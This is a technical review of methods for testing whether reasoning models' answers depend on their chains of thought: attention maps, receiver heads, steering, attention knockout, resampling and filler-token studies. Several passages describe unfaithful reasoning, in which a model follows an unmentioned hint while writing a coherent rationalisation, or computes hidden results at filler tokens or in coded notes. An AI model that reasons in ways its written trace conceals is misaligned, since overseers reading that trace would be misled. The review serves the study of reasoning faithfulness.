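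In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, the model is solving a problem about coloured cubes. It goes back and forth between totals of 22 and 35 before its reasoning settles on 35, the correct answer. The answer section then returns to the interpretation that leads to 22. Its attention is spread widely over the trace, and the centroids oscillate within one region instead of moving forward. Although the answer did not follow the reasoning's conclusion, it could still have drawn on the reasoning, since several earlier passages in the trace argue for 22. The researchers say that such cases are rare.

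### What the steering experiment can isolate

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by encouraging orderly reading. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The ordinary steering vector was the average activation over 700 correct solutions minus the average over 700 incorrect ones. For their own version, they started with 875 of each, kept the 80% of correct solutions with the highest SRQ and the 80% of incorrect solutions with the lowest, and calculated separate vectors for the reasoning and the answer.

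The largest gain on GSM8K was 2.6 points, from 85.8% to 88.4% for R1-Llama-8B. Ordinary steering with the same technique had already reached 87.5%, so the SRQ version added only 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. That is about one standard error for a single accuracy figure. However, the SRQ version beat ordinary steering in all 27 comparisons across three models, three datasets and three steering techniques. These comparisons overlap, but such a consistent improvement is unlikely to be only noise.

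It is much less clear that better reading caused the improvement. Both kinds of vector point from incorrect solutions towards correct ones, so they can capture any difference between the two, such as confidence or the number of arithmetic errors. The SRQ filter may just make the contrast clearer by removing messy correct solutions and tidy incorrect ones.

A "same pool" control tests whether the SRQ version benefited from a larger pool of candidates. The researchers applied the filter to the same 700 correct and 700 incorrect solutions that ordinary steering used, which left 560 of each. The resulting vectors did as well as the ordinary ones or slightly better, so the larger pool is probably not the main reason for the gain. The control doesn't show that the filter works because of attention, since selecting short or confident solutions might have done just as well. The two filtered sets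 also still differ in correctness.

Steering only the answer is a better test of reading, because the model has to work with reasoning it wrote without steering. R1-Llama-8B scored 86.6% this way, compared with 85.8% without steering and 88.1% when the researchers used the same technique on both the reasoning and the answer. Much of the gain thus seems to require changing the reasoning the model writes. The 0.8-point gain from steering only the answer is consistent with better reading, but is again small enough to be noise.

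A cleaner experiment would build the vector from correct solutions alone, subtracting low-SRQ solutions from high-SRQ ones, and then check whether steering moves the centroids as intended. Chen and colleagues report that the model's confidence rose slightly after steering, from 82.8% to 84.1%, but they don't report measuring whether its attention became more orderly.

### Receiver heads and broadcasting sentences

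Bogdan and colleagues analyze whole sentences, which are easier to interpret than thousands of separate tokens. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to generate one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten competition problems, with an average of 144 sentences per trace. For every head, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, which reduces a table of about 4,200 by 4,200 tokens to one of 144 by 144 sentences. A sentence's score for that head is the average attention it receives from sentences at least four positions later.

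Some heads give most sentences similar scores, while others produce a few tall spikes. To measure how narrow a head's focus is, Bogdan and colleagues calculated the kurtosis of its scores:

$$
\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{m_s-\bar m}{\sigma}\right)^4
$$

Here $m_s$ is the score of sentence *s*, $\bar m$ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of sentences. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme scores dominate the result. If half of 100 sentences have one score and half have another, the kurtosis is 1. If 99 have the same score and one differs, the kurtosis is about 98. The researchers call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, and the sentences those heads attend to broadcasting sentences.

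Kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution but not its size, so a head can qualify while giving almost all its attention to the first token. A secondary sink inside a sentence could also produce a spike. Averaging over tokens makes this more likely in short sentences, because one heavily attended token raises the average six times as much in a five-token sentence as in a thirty-token one. The method therefore needs a screen for sinks first.

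The same heads tend to focus narrowly across different problems. Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values correlated at 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

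A sentence's receiver-head score probably comes partly from the text itself. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) took 128 mathematics traces written by R1-Qwen-7B and ran them through both that model and Llama-3.2-3B, which had not yet been trained on them. They scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads, and the two rankings still correlated at 0.70. A sentence can therefore score highly because of its wording or position, whether or not the model that wrote it made any special use of it.

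Position affects the scores in two opposing ways. Having fewer competitors for attention raises the scores of early sentences, and being closer on average to the text that follows raises the scores of late ones. Bogdan and colleagues ignored nearby sentences to reduce the second effect but did not otherwise correct for position. They say that exploratory checks gave no sign that position bias invalidated their findings.

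### The sentences that attract attention

Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and least to sentences that carry out calculations. In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs. Its first guess is 20, based on four binary digits per hexadecimal digit. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and the correct answer of 19. The model then points out the conflict with its first guess, repeats the arithmetic and traces the error to counting a leading zero. The receiver heads attended mostly to sentences that began one of these stages or stated its conclusion.

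To test whether such sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling, having the model continue a trace 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it. They compared the first set with the runs in the second set where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. The model's accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, because without it the model often stayed with methods that led to the wrong answer.

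Across the 20 traces, a sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The correlation was positive in 18 traces, so the link appears to be real, but it is weak. It accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in rank, though noise in the resampling would lower the measured correlation somewhat. A researcher can use receiver-head scores to choose sentences for tests that need more compute, but many important sentences will have low scores.

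Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the model needed its receiver heads by disabling them. The model's normal accuracy on 32 problems was 64.1%. Disabling 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Disabling 512 of them, out of 1,920 heads in total, lowered accuracy to 27.7%, while disabling the same number of other heads in each layer lowered it to 37.3%, though the two sets overlapped somewhat in the late layers. Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but most of the drop came from disabling over a quarter of the model's heads, whichever ones they were. Because the heads were disabled throughout each run, the model also wrote different reasoning, so the experiment can't show what the answer needed to read.

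The basic scores provide little evidence about what the answer reads, because they average attention from later sentences of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues also analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of resampled runs gave the same answer. To map what the answer reads, a researcher should recalculate the averages using attention from the answer tokens alone, and choose heads by how focused their attention from those tokens is.

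The two maps can differ greatly, because an answer can depend on a step it barely attends to. In the hexadecimal problem, the answer may attend only to a late sentence containing "19 bits", while the sentences that produced the 19 attend to 419,430. The scores within the reasoning can suggest where such indirect dependence begins.

### Comparing faithful and unfaithful traces

No published study seems to have compared centroids or receiver-head scores between traces independently labelled as faithful and unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides suitable labels, from experts who judged the traces one at a time. Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, and their labels are likely to miss some well-written rationalisations.

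Answer correctness would complicate such a comparison. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful traces in this benchmark had incorrect answers. Using only whether the answer was wrong to detect unfaithful traces gave an AUROC of 0.696. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful trace higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, and 0.5 is chance.

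Orderly reading could look like a sign of faithfulness even if it depended only on whether the answer was correct. The benchmark has 682 faithful and 107 unfaithful traces with correct answers, and 281 faithful and 233 unfaithful traces with incorrect answers. Suppose that, regardless of faithfulness, orderly reading occurs in 96% of correct and 8% of incorrect solutions, the rates in the balanced set from Chen and colleagues. It would then appear in about 70% of the faithful traces but only 36% of the unfaithful ones. Analysing correct and incorrect answers separately would remove the difference.

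The closest work on labelled traces uses activations instead of attention. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translated the residual stream into words at different layers and stages of the reasoning, then trained a classifier on how these readings changed. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces) was about 0.74 over five datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. They paired faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find the words that distinguish the two groups. This removes differences in topic, but the faithful trace may still be correct more often than the unfaithful one. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, uses resampling instead of attention to examine traces influenced by unmentioned hints.

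An informal project by a blogger called angkul compared receiver heads in 109 faithful and 109 unfaithful traces from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The heads gave 50.6% of their attention to the reasoning in the faithful traces and 44.0% in the unfaithful ones. However, the two groups came from different prompts, and biasing text in a prompt gives the heads something else to attend to, so the result justifies little more than running a better experiment.

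Hinted questions could provide a controlled comparison. In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answers E to a multiple-choice question, then switches to the correct answer, B, after a hint. Its new derivation is coherent and never mentions the hint. A researcher could compare traces like this with others in which the model sees the same kind of hint but would have answered correctly without it. The prompts would match and all the answers would be correct, so neither the prompts nor correctness could explain a difference in attention.

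## Judging what an attention score proves

In a standard transformer, an answer can depend on the content of the reasoning only if it can attend to that reasoning, either directly or through other positions. But even an answer that attends to the reasoning a great deal might be the same without it. Low attention is therefore potentially stronger evidence than high attention, but measured attention is never zero, and a small amount can be enough for the answer to depend on the reasoning.

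### What an absence of attention rules out

If no position after the reasoning can attend to any position inside it, in any head or layer, then replacing the chain of thought with different text of the same length can't change the probabilities the model gives for its answer. At the first position after the reasoning, the vector entering the bottom layer depends only on that position's own token, so it stays the same. The attention part of the layer adds information from the question, which hasn't changed, and the feedforward part works on this position alone, so the vector leaving the layer also stays the same. The same argument applies to every higher layer, and therefore to the probabilities for the first answer token and then for each later one.

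This is the sense in which reading is necessary for dependence. The argument is about attention that cannot happen, as when a researcher blocks it. Measured weights are harder to interpret, because the softmax gives every available position some weight. A small share does limit what a head can fetch. If a head gives the reasoning *R* a total weight of *r*, the part of its output that comes from the reasoning can be no longer than *r* times the longest transformed value vector there:

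$$
\Big\lVert \sum_{j\in R} a_{ij}\,W_O v_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; r\,\max_{j\in R}\lVert W_O v_j\rVert
$$

With a reading share of *r* = 0.001 and a maximum length of 1, a head can add at most 0.001. But 1,024 such heads could together add about 1 if their contributions all pointed the same way, and later layers can amplify a small change. A low reading share therefore makes it less likely that the model depends on its chain of thought, but doesn't rule it out.

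Measured weights also describe only the trace the model wrote. The weights depend partly on the keys at the reasoning positions, so different reasoning could attract more attention. For example, a head might attend to corrections such as "no, the perimeter is 32". The triangle derivation contains none, so this head would put nearly all its weight on the first token. If someone inserted a correction, the head would attend to it and the answer might change. If it did, the answer would depend on the reasoning even though this head barely attended to the original version.

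The length of the trace can matter as well as its content. In many models, the score between a query and a key depends partly on the distance between their positions. Deleting a 3,000-token trace brings the question 3,000 tokens closer to the answer, which can change how strongly the answer attends to the question. If the answer changes after the deletion, the shift in position may be the cause, rather than the loss of the derivation. Replacing the trace with other text of the same length avoids this shift.

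Some newer models also have recurrent layers, which update a running summary as they move through the text. This summary carries information from the reasoning to the answer without any attention weights. If a researcher blocks all attention to the reasoning in such a hybrid model, information can still reach the answer through the recurrent layers, so the argument applies only if the researcher blocks that route too.

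### Relays

An answer can also depend on a step through a relay, a later position that has taken in information from earlier reasoning and passes it on. Suppose the attention row used to produce the "30" in the answer has a weight of 0.001 on the step "25 + 144 = 169" and 0.40 on the derivation's last sentence. If that sentence has a weight of 0.50 on the step, the indirect route has a weight of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, or 200 times the direct one. Multiplying weights is only a rough guide, because it ignores what the value vectors contain.

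The reading share includes this relay because the last sentence is part of the reasoning. It leaves out relays that come after the reasoning, such as the closing marker or the opening lines of the answer. In the three distilled models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the answer's own tokens received more attention than the reasoning did. When such a model writes its final result, it may get a number from an earlier part of the answer, which in turn got it from the derivation.

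Relays also occur in very large models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and the place for its answer. Without filler, the share of attention from DeepSeek V3's answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question's share in that layer fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots attended to the question. The model's accuracy rose on all four kinds of problem in the study, so the drop in direct attention does not by itself show that the model was using the question less.

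In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) show more directly how a relay can hide dependence. They trained small transformers to reason in vectors instead of words. At each step, the model's final vector becomes its next input, which they call a continuous thought. The models had to decide which of two points in a network could be reached from a given start. When the model answered, about 50% of its first-layer attention went to the last thought and only 1.4% to all the earlier ones combined.

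To test whether the earlier thoughts mattered, the researchers replaced up to eight of them with random noise and let the model compute the rest of the chain. When they restored the original last thought just before the answer, accuracy stayed at about 99%. When they kept the last thought the model had computed from the noisy ones, accuracy fell sharply. The earlier thoughts were equally damaged in both cases, so the model seems to need them only to produce the last one.

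The attention figures are less informative than the interventions. The model predicts the answer at the position of the last thought, so the 50% is attention from that position to itself. The models also had two layers and were trained from scratch, and a vector can carry far more information than a written token. A language model has much more opportunity to attend directly to an earlier step.

Training may nevertheless encourage this pattern. Gatmiry and colleagues analysed a one-layer model learning the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). They proved that a single large training step can move 99% of the attention to the latest thought with probability at least 1/4. The proof assumes that this thought already contains the parity of the earlier bits. They leave open whether one thought could summarise enough for a task like writing a mathematical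 proof, which may require combining several earlier conclusions.

### Why a high reading share is not enough

Even a large attention weight has little effect on the answer if the value vector contains nothing relevant to it. The direct contribution of position *j* to the answer's logit is

$$
\ell_{ij}=a_{ij}\;u\cdot(W_O v_j)
$$

where *u* is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit, leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply before the last step. Suppose that a head gives the reasoning a weight of 0.70, but the values there would raise the logit of "30" by only 0.01 if the head attended to nothing else. The reasoning then contributes 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. A question token with a weight of 0.05 and a value worth 4 contributes 0.05 × 4 = 0.20. The question token has one fourteenth of the attention but nearly 29 times the effect. If a rival answer's logit stays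 the same, the question token multiplies the odds of "30" by about 1.22, and the reasoning by about 1.007.

Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors may not reveal this, because it ignores direction. $\ell_{ij}$ accounts for direction but measures only what a head adds directly to the output. A later layer could turn information with almost no direct effect into a decisive change, so a contribution of 0.007 does not prove independence.

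Heads can also cancel each other out. One head might give the derivation's "30" a weight of 0.60 and raise the answer's logit by 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.9, while another gives it a weight of 0.45 and lowers the logit by 0.45 × 2 = 0.9. Their attention to that token averages 0.525, but together they leave the logit unchanged.

Some of the attention relates to the answer's layout and notation. A head may attend to line breaks in the reasoning to help place the next paragraph break, or to an earlier formula to reuse its notation. Attention to punctuation is particularly hard to interpret, because a heavily attended full stop could be an attention sink, a layout cue, or a token that carries information from the preceding sentence.

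Copied wording is a subtler problem because it involves real dependence. If the reasoning calls the third side *c*, the answer will probably call it *c* too. Changing the letter in the reasoning would change it in the answer, but the perimeter would still be 30 cm. A researcher who measures the effect on every answer token could therefore find strong dependence that has nothing to do with the result. A better test is the logit difference between "30" and "32" at the point where the model gives the result.

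The same amount of attention can even accompany opposite outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. When the pressure to produce the word was highest, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention if the model then used it and 0.012 if it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These figures average over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently.

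### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar question before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Many papers displayed attention weights over a text to explain a classifier's decision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights explained such decisions, mainly using recurrent networks that process a text in both directions. These networks had a single attention mechanism that took a weighted average of the vectors at each word and passed it to a final layer.

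If attention weights explain a prediction, the words with the most weight should be the ones that matter to it. Jain and Wallace measured a word's importance by how sensitive the output was to it (its gradient) and by how much the output changed when they removed it. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of posts about hockey and baseball.

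They then changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", but the researchers found weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly rearranging the weights in that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, they could find very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts. They could do this much less often for patients the model identified as diabetic, where a few words in the medical notes probably determine the prediction.

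In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, while Jain and Wallace had chosen new ones for each text separately, without showing that any model would produce them. A 179-word review has 179 weights to adjust, and the output is a single number, so it's unsurprising that many combinations give nearly the same output.

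They also checked whether the models needed attention at all by fixing every weight at the same value. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Rearranging weights that the model doesn't need will have little effect. On the diabetes data, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models, called adversaries, to match the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different from the original's as possible. To see which weights carried useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

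| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were generally much more useful than the adversary's, so they seem to contain some real information about which words matter. But adversaries could predict about as well as the original models with quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, and that people looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. Jain and Wallace's main warning therefore still holds, although the weights can vary less freely than their experiment suggested.

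The problem of multiple solutions is worse in a long reasoning trace. Suppose a head can attend to 3,201 positions and its value vectors have 128 dimensions. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes 128 conditions on the weights, and making them add up to 1 imposes another. That leaves at least 3,072 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing the output. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions several repairs that followed the dispute, including a proposed correction for weights of this kind. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the head's queries and keys could not produce most of these patterns.

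Jain and Wallace's results for simpler models may be the most relevant to transformers. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network weakened the correlation by mixing information from the whole text into each word's vector. A transformer also mixes information across positions, so labelling an attention weight with the word at that position can be misleading.

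The parallel with classifiers is inexact. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so it is harder for altered weights to produce the same output than in a yes-or-no classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that the weights were already harder to rearrange in the most open-ended question-answering task. But the classifiers' input came from people, whereas a reasoning model writes the text it later attends to. The question can therefore determine both the reasoning and the answer, making them agree even if the model doesn't use the reasoning to reach the answer.

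*Order in the Court* reports that some researchers wondered why anyone would try to make attention faithful when direct measures of importance already existed. Intervening on a chain of thought directly measures how much the model depends on it, though attention takes less compute and can suggest where to intervene.

### Depending on text that explains nothing

Even perfect evidence that a model's answer depends on its chain of thought would not show that the reasoning is faithful. Filler tokens are the clearest example, because a row of dots contains no reasoning that could be faithful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three codes in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are ignored. For the codes 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10 + 73 + 27 gives 00.

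A model can solve this puzzle by working on many pairs at once. One dot attends to 73 and 27 and holds their sum, 90, in its activations. In the next layer, it attends to 10, the code that cancels the sum. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. With twelve codes, models with dots reached 100% accuracy, while those that answered immediately got 66%, close to guessing. To check that the computation at the dots was useful, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number.

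These models needed special training. Half of their examples had a written chain of thought listing the sum of every pair, which showed them a method that works in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better than those without dots, and training on chains of thought whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not help either. Pfau and colleagues also cited evidence that commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

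Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, examples of questions followed by filler. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, so the choice of token mattered little, although scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, so the extra length alone was probably not responsible for the gains.

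The researchers tested whether the model's answer depended on its activations at the dots, using questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They copied the keys and values at 100 dots from one run into another whose question involved a different fact but the same added number. The answer to the first run's question rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore affected the answer, even though the dots themselves were identical in both runs.

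Filler cannot replace every kind of reasoning. The next token is a dot whatever the model has computed, so the model can't pass a result back to its bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues explain that filler therefore gives a transformer more room for parallel work but doesn't let it carry out an arbitrarily long series of dependent steps. The experiments show that a model can depend on the computation at a series of positions without depending on the words there, but they don't show that ordinary reasoning text works like filler.

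Words can also carry information without meaning what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, and who can read a whiteboard and add one word before the next wipe. Anything the person works out is lost unless they write it down or can work it out again from the board. Their notes only have to make sense to them. The keys and values that a model keeps from earlier positions don't give it any memory beyond the text, because it could recompute them exactly from the text.

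The notes can be incomplete as well as coded. Besides the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number, Levy and colleagues imagine one that computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second. For the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, it would write 1, 5 and 42. The written numbers are correct, and the program uses them to continue, but 2 and 14 never appear. A reader also couldn't tell from the written numbers which method produced them.

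These examples show that a model can depend on its reasoning text even when the text is not faithful, but not how often this happens in trained models. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning text left out factors that influenced the answer, and they treat it as settled that the text is not a faithful explanation, which seems too strong a claim about every trace. They also suggest why words might keep their usual meanings: models learn from vast amounts of ordinary language, and an elaborate code could require extra computation that this training does not encourage. Attention weights are of little help in determining whether a model uses the usual meanings or a code. A head that attends to "15" in the coded Catalan sequence could give it the same weight whether later layers treat the number as 15 or as 5.

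## Blocking attention to the reasoning

Attention suppression, which many papers call attention knockout, measures how much a model's output depends on attention between particular positions. A researcher stops chosen positions from attending to others and checks how the output changes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), which applied the method to a model trained on a symbolic reasoning task, credits it to Geva and colleagues (2023). The calculation is simple, but the result depends on which positions the researcher blocks and on what else the blocking disrupts in the model.

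### How suppression works

Each attention weight starts as a score, which the softmax turns into a positive number. To block a position, the researcher sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the position gets a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again. If the blocked set *B* had a total weight of $r_i$ in row *i*, the new weights are

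$$
\tilde a_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\in B\\[2pt] \dfrac{a_{ij}}{1-r_i} & j\notin B\end{cases}
$$

If a reasoning token, a question token and the first token have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the reasoning token raises the other two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, roughly three times what they were.

This growth affects what the experiment measures. Suppose that, with a head's full attention, the reasoning token would raise the logit of "30" by 1.5, the question token by 1.0 and the first token by nothing. Before the block, the head adds about 1.00 from the reasoning and 0.24 from the question, or 1.24 in total. After the block it adds 0.73, all from the question. The logit falls by only 0.51, although the reasoning had supplied 1.00. In general, the weighted average of the values changes by

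$$
\Delta_i=r_i\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}}-\bar v_B)
$$

where $\bar v_B$ and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ are the average values at the blocked and remaining positions, weighted by attention. Blocking therefore compares the reasoning with whatever else the head can attend to. If the question's values contain the same information, the output will hardly change.

These formulas are exact only in the lowest blocked layer. In higher layers, the queries, keys and values also change, so the researcher has to rerun the model. The simplest way is to keep the transcript fixed and compare the predictions just before the "30", using the logit difference between "30" and "32" or the KL divergence.

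Using a fixed transcript can hide the model's dependence on its reasoning, because reasoning models often restate the solution in the answer. If the answer already includes "5 + 12 + 13 =", the model can predict 30 from those words without access to the reasoning. The researcher can replace the answer with a short lead-in such as "The perimeter is", or let the model write a new answer with the block in place. The block should also cover the marker that closes the reasoning, because otherwise the result can reach the answer through the marker.

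### Choosing what to block

Different blocks answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Positions that lose access | What they can no longer attend to | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | All of the reasoning | The answer draws directly on the reasoning |
| Answer tokens | One sentence | The answer draws directly on that sentence |
| All later tokens | One sentence | The answer draws on the sentence, directly or through relays |
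| Answer tokens, in a band of layers | All of the reasoning | Information from the reasoning reaches the answer in those layers |
| Answer tokens, in selected heads | All of the reasoning | Those heads carry information from the reasoning |

Blocking attention in bands of layers can reveal the order in which information moves. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied models that answer a question and then state how confident they are. Stopping an intermediate token from attending to the answer had an effect in layers 22 to 28. Stopping the confidence position from attending to that intermediate token had an effect in later layers, so the information seems to move from the answer to the intermediate token and then to the stated confidence. Blocking too narrow a band can miss a route, because the same information may also move in neighbouring layers.

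Researchers who block attention in only some heads should not choose those heads based on the effect they hope to find. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined models with thinking switched off, where an empty reasoning block comes before the response. It stopped the response from attending to that block in the 5% or 1% of heads that attended to it most. Because the heads were ranked by attention, the selection could not guarantee a large effect.

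A researcher can also block attention to every position except one. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did this with models that reason in vectors instead of words, letting the answer token attend to only one of the reasoning vectors or their markers at a time. This tests whether access to one position is enough, whereas an ordinary block tests whether the model needs the positions it blocks.

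### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a sentence is the change in the output when only the answer loses access to it. The total effect is the change when every later position does, so it includes anything that relays would have passed on. *OBC-Prune* (2026) calculates an average total effect for sentence *k* as

$$
E_k=\frac{1}{T-b_k}\sum_{t=b_k+1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,\tilde p_t^{(k)}\big)
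$$

Here $b_k$ is the position of the sentence's last token, $T$ is the length of the transcript, and $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t^{(k)}$ are the model's predictions without and with the block. A researcher studying the answer would average over the answer tokens alone.

The two effects differ when a later sentence relays information from a step to the answer. Suppose again that the answer's attention weight is 0.001 on the step "25 + 144 = 169" and 0.40 on the derivation's last sentence, which has already collected information from the step. Blocking attention to the step from the answer alone might reduce the logit difference from 2.2 to 2.19. Blocking it from every later position might reduce the difference to 0.9, because the last sentence could no longer pass on the step's information. Someone who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the step was irrelevant.

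*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) measured this kind of redundancy in a model that takes images as well as text. The relevant information could reach the final position directly from one earlier token or through the tokens in between. The model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases when the direct route was blocked, in 90.6% when only the tokens in between were blocked from attending to the earlier token, and in 25.3% when both routes were blocked. The separate losses add up to 9.7 percentage points, but the joint loss was 74.7. A small direct effect is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a passage, and adding up direct effects can badly underestimate dependence.

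Even when the total effect is measured, information from the blocked step can still reach the model through the later text, which stays the same. If every later token is blocked from attending to "25 + 144 = 169", the next sentence may still contain "the square root of 169", which reveals the result because the model wrote it when it could attend to the step. Blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence in every layer is equivalent to deleting the sentence while keeping the original position numbers. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used deletion to study a model playing the prisoner's dilemma, and measured how the predictions changed in later sentences. Neither method shows what the model would have written if the sentence had never been there.

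Other papers use these terms differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses "direct effect" in its causal analysis of hints to mean how much a hint in the prompt changes the answer when the chain of thought stays fixed. Bogdan and colleagues say their suppression experiment isolates direct effects because the later text doesn't change. But they block attention from every later token, so by the definitions above they measure total effects.

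### Suppression and resampling in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues tested suppression on the same 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that they used to study receiver heads. The traces come from ten problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one sentence at a time and blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then calculated the KL divergence at each later token, took the logarithms, and averaged them within each later sentence. This produced a matrix of scores for each sentence's effect on each later sentence.

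In the hexadecimal problem, the matrix linked several widely separated sentences. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero affects the number of bits. Blocking attention to it had an especially large effect on sentence 43, which gives the conflicting result of 19 bits, and on sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros don't count. The matrix also linked sentence 32, where the model calculates 419,430, to sentence 59, where it confirms that number. These links make sense, but they come from one trace that the researchers chose as an illustration.

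To check the scores, Bogdan and colleagues compared them with a second matrix from resampling, which does let the later text change. Resampling compares runs that keep sentence *i* with runs in which the model replaces it with a sentence of a different meaning. The effect of sentence *i* on a later sentence *j* is then

$$
I(i\to j)=P(j\text{ appears}\mid i\text{ kept})-P(j\text{ appears}\mid i\text{ replaced})
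$$

A run counts as containing sentence *j* if the embedding (a vector that represents meaning) of one of its sentences has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the embedding of *j*. If a match appears in 60% of the runs that keep sentence *i* and 30% of those that replace it, the effect of *i* on *j* is 0.30. In a problem about the digits in printed page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the chance that a later sentence would start that count. Effects can also be negative, as when stating the total number of 4s lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22.

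In the same runs, plans and expressions of uncertainty changed the distribution of final answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. Calculations had the largest effects under a different method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This difference makes sense because the calculations may be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan, and resampling then counts their effect as part of the plan's.

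Resampling takes much more computation than suppression. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, while suppression needs 144 additional passes over the existing text. Resampling can also be imprecise when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning.

The two matrices had a positive rank correlation in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). These correlations correspond to about 4% and 12% of the variation in rank. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, given the noise in resampling and the differences between the methods. One difference is that KL divergence is never negative, so suppression does not show whether a sentence makes a later one more or less likely.

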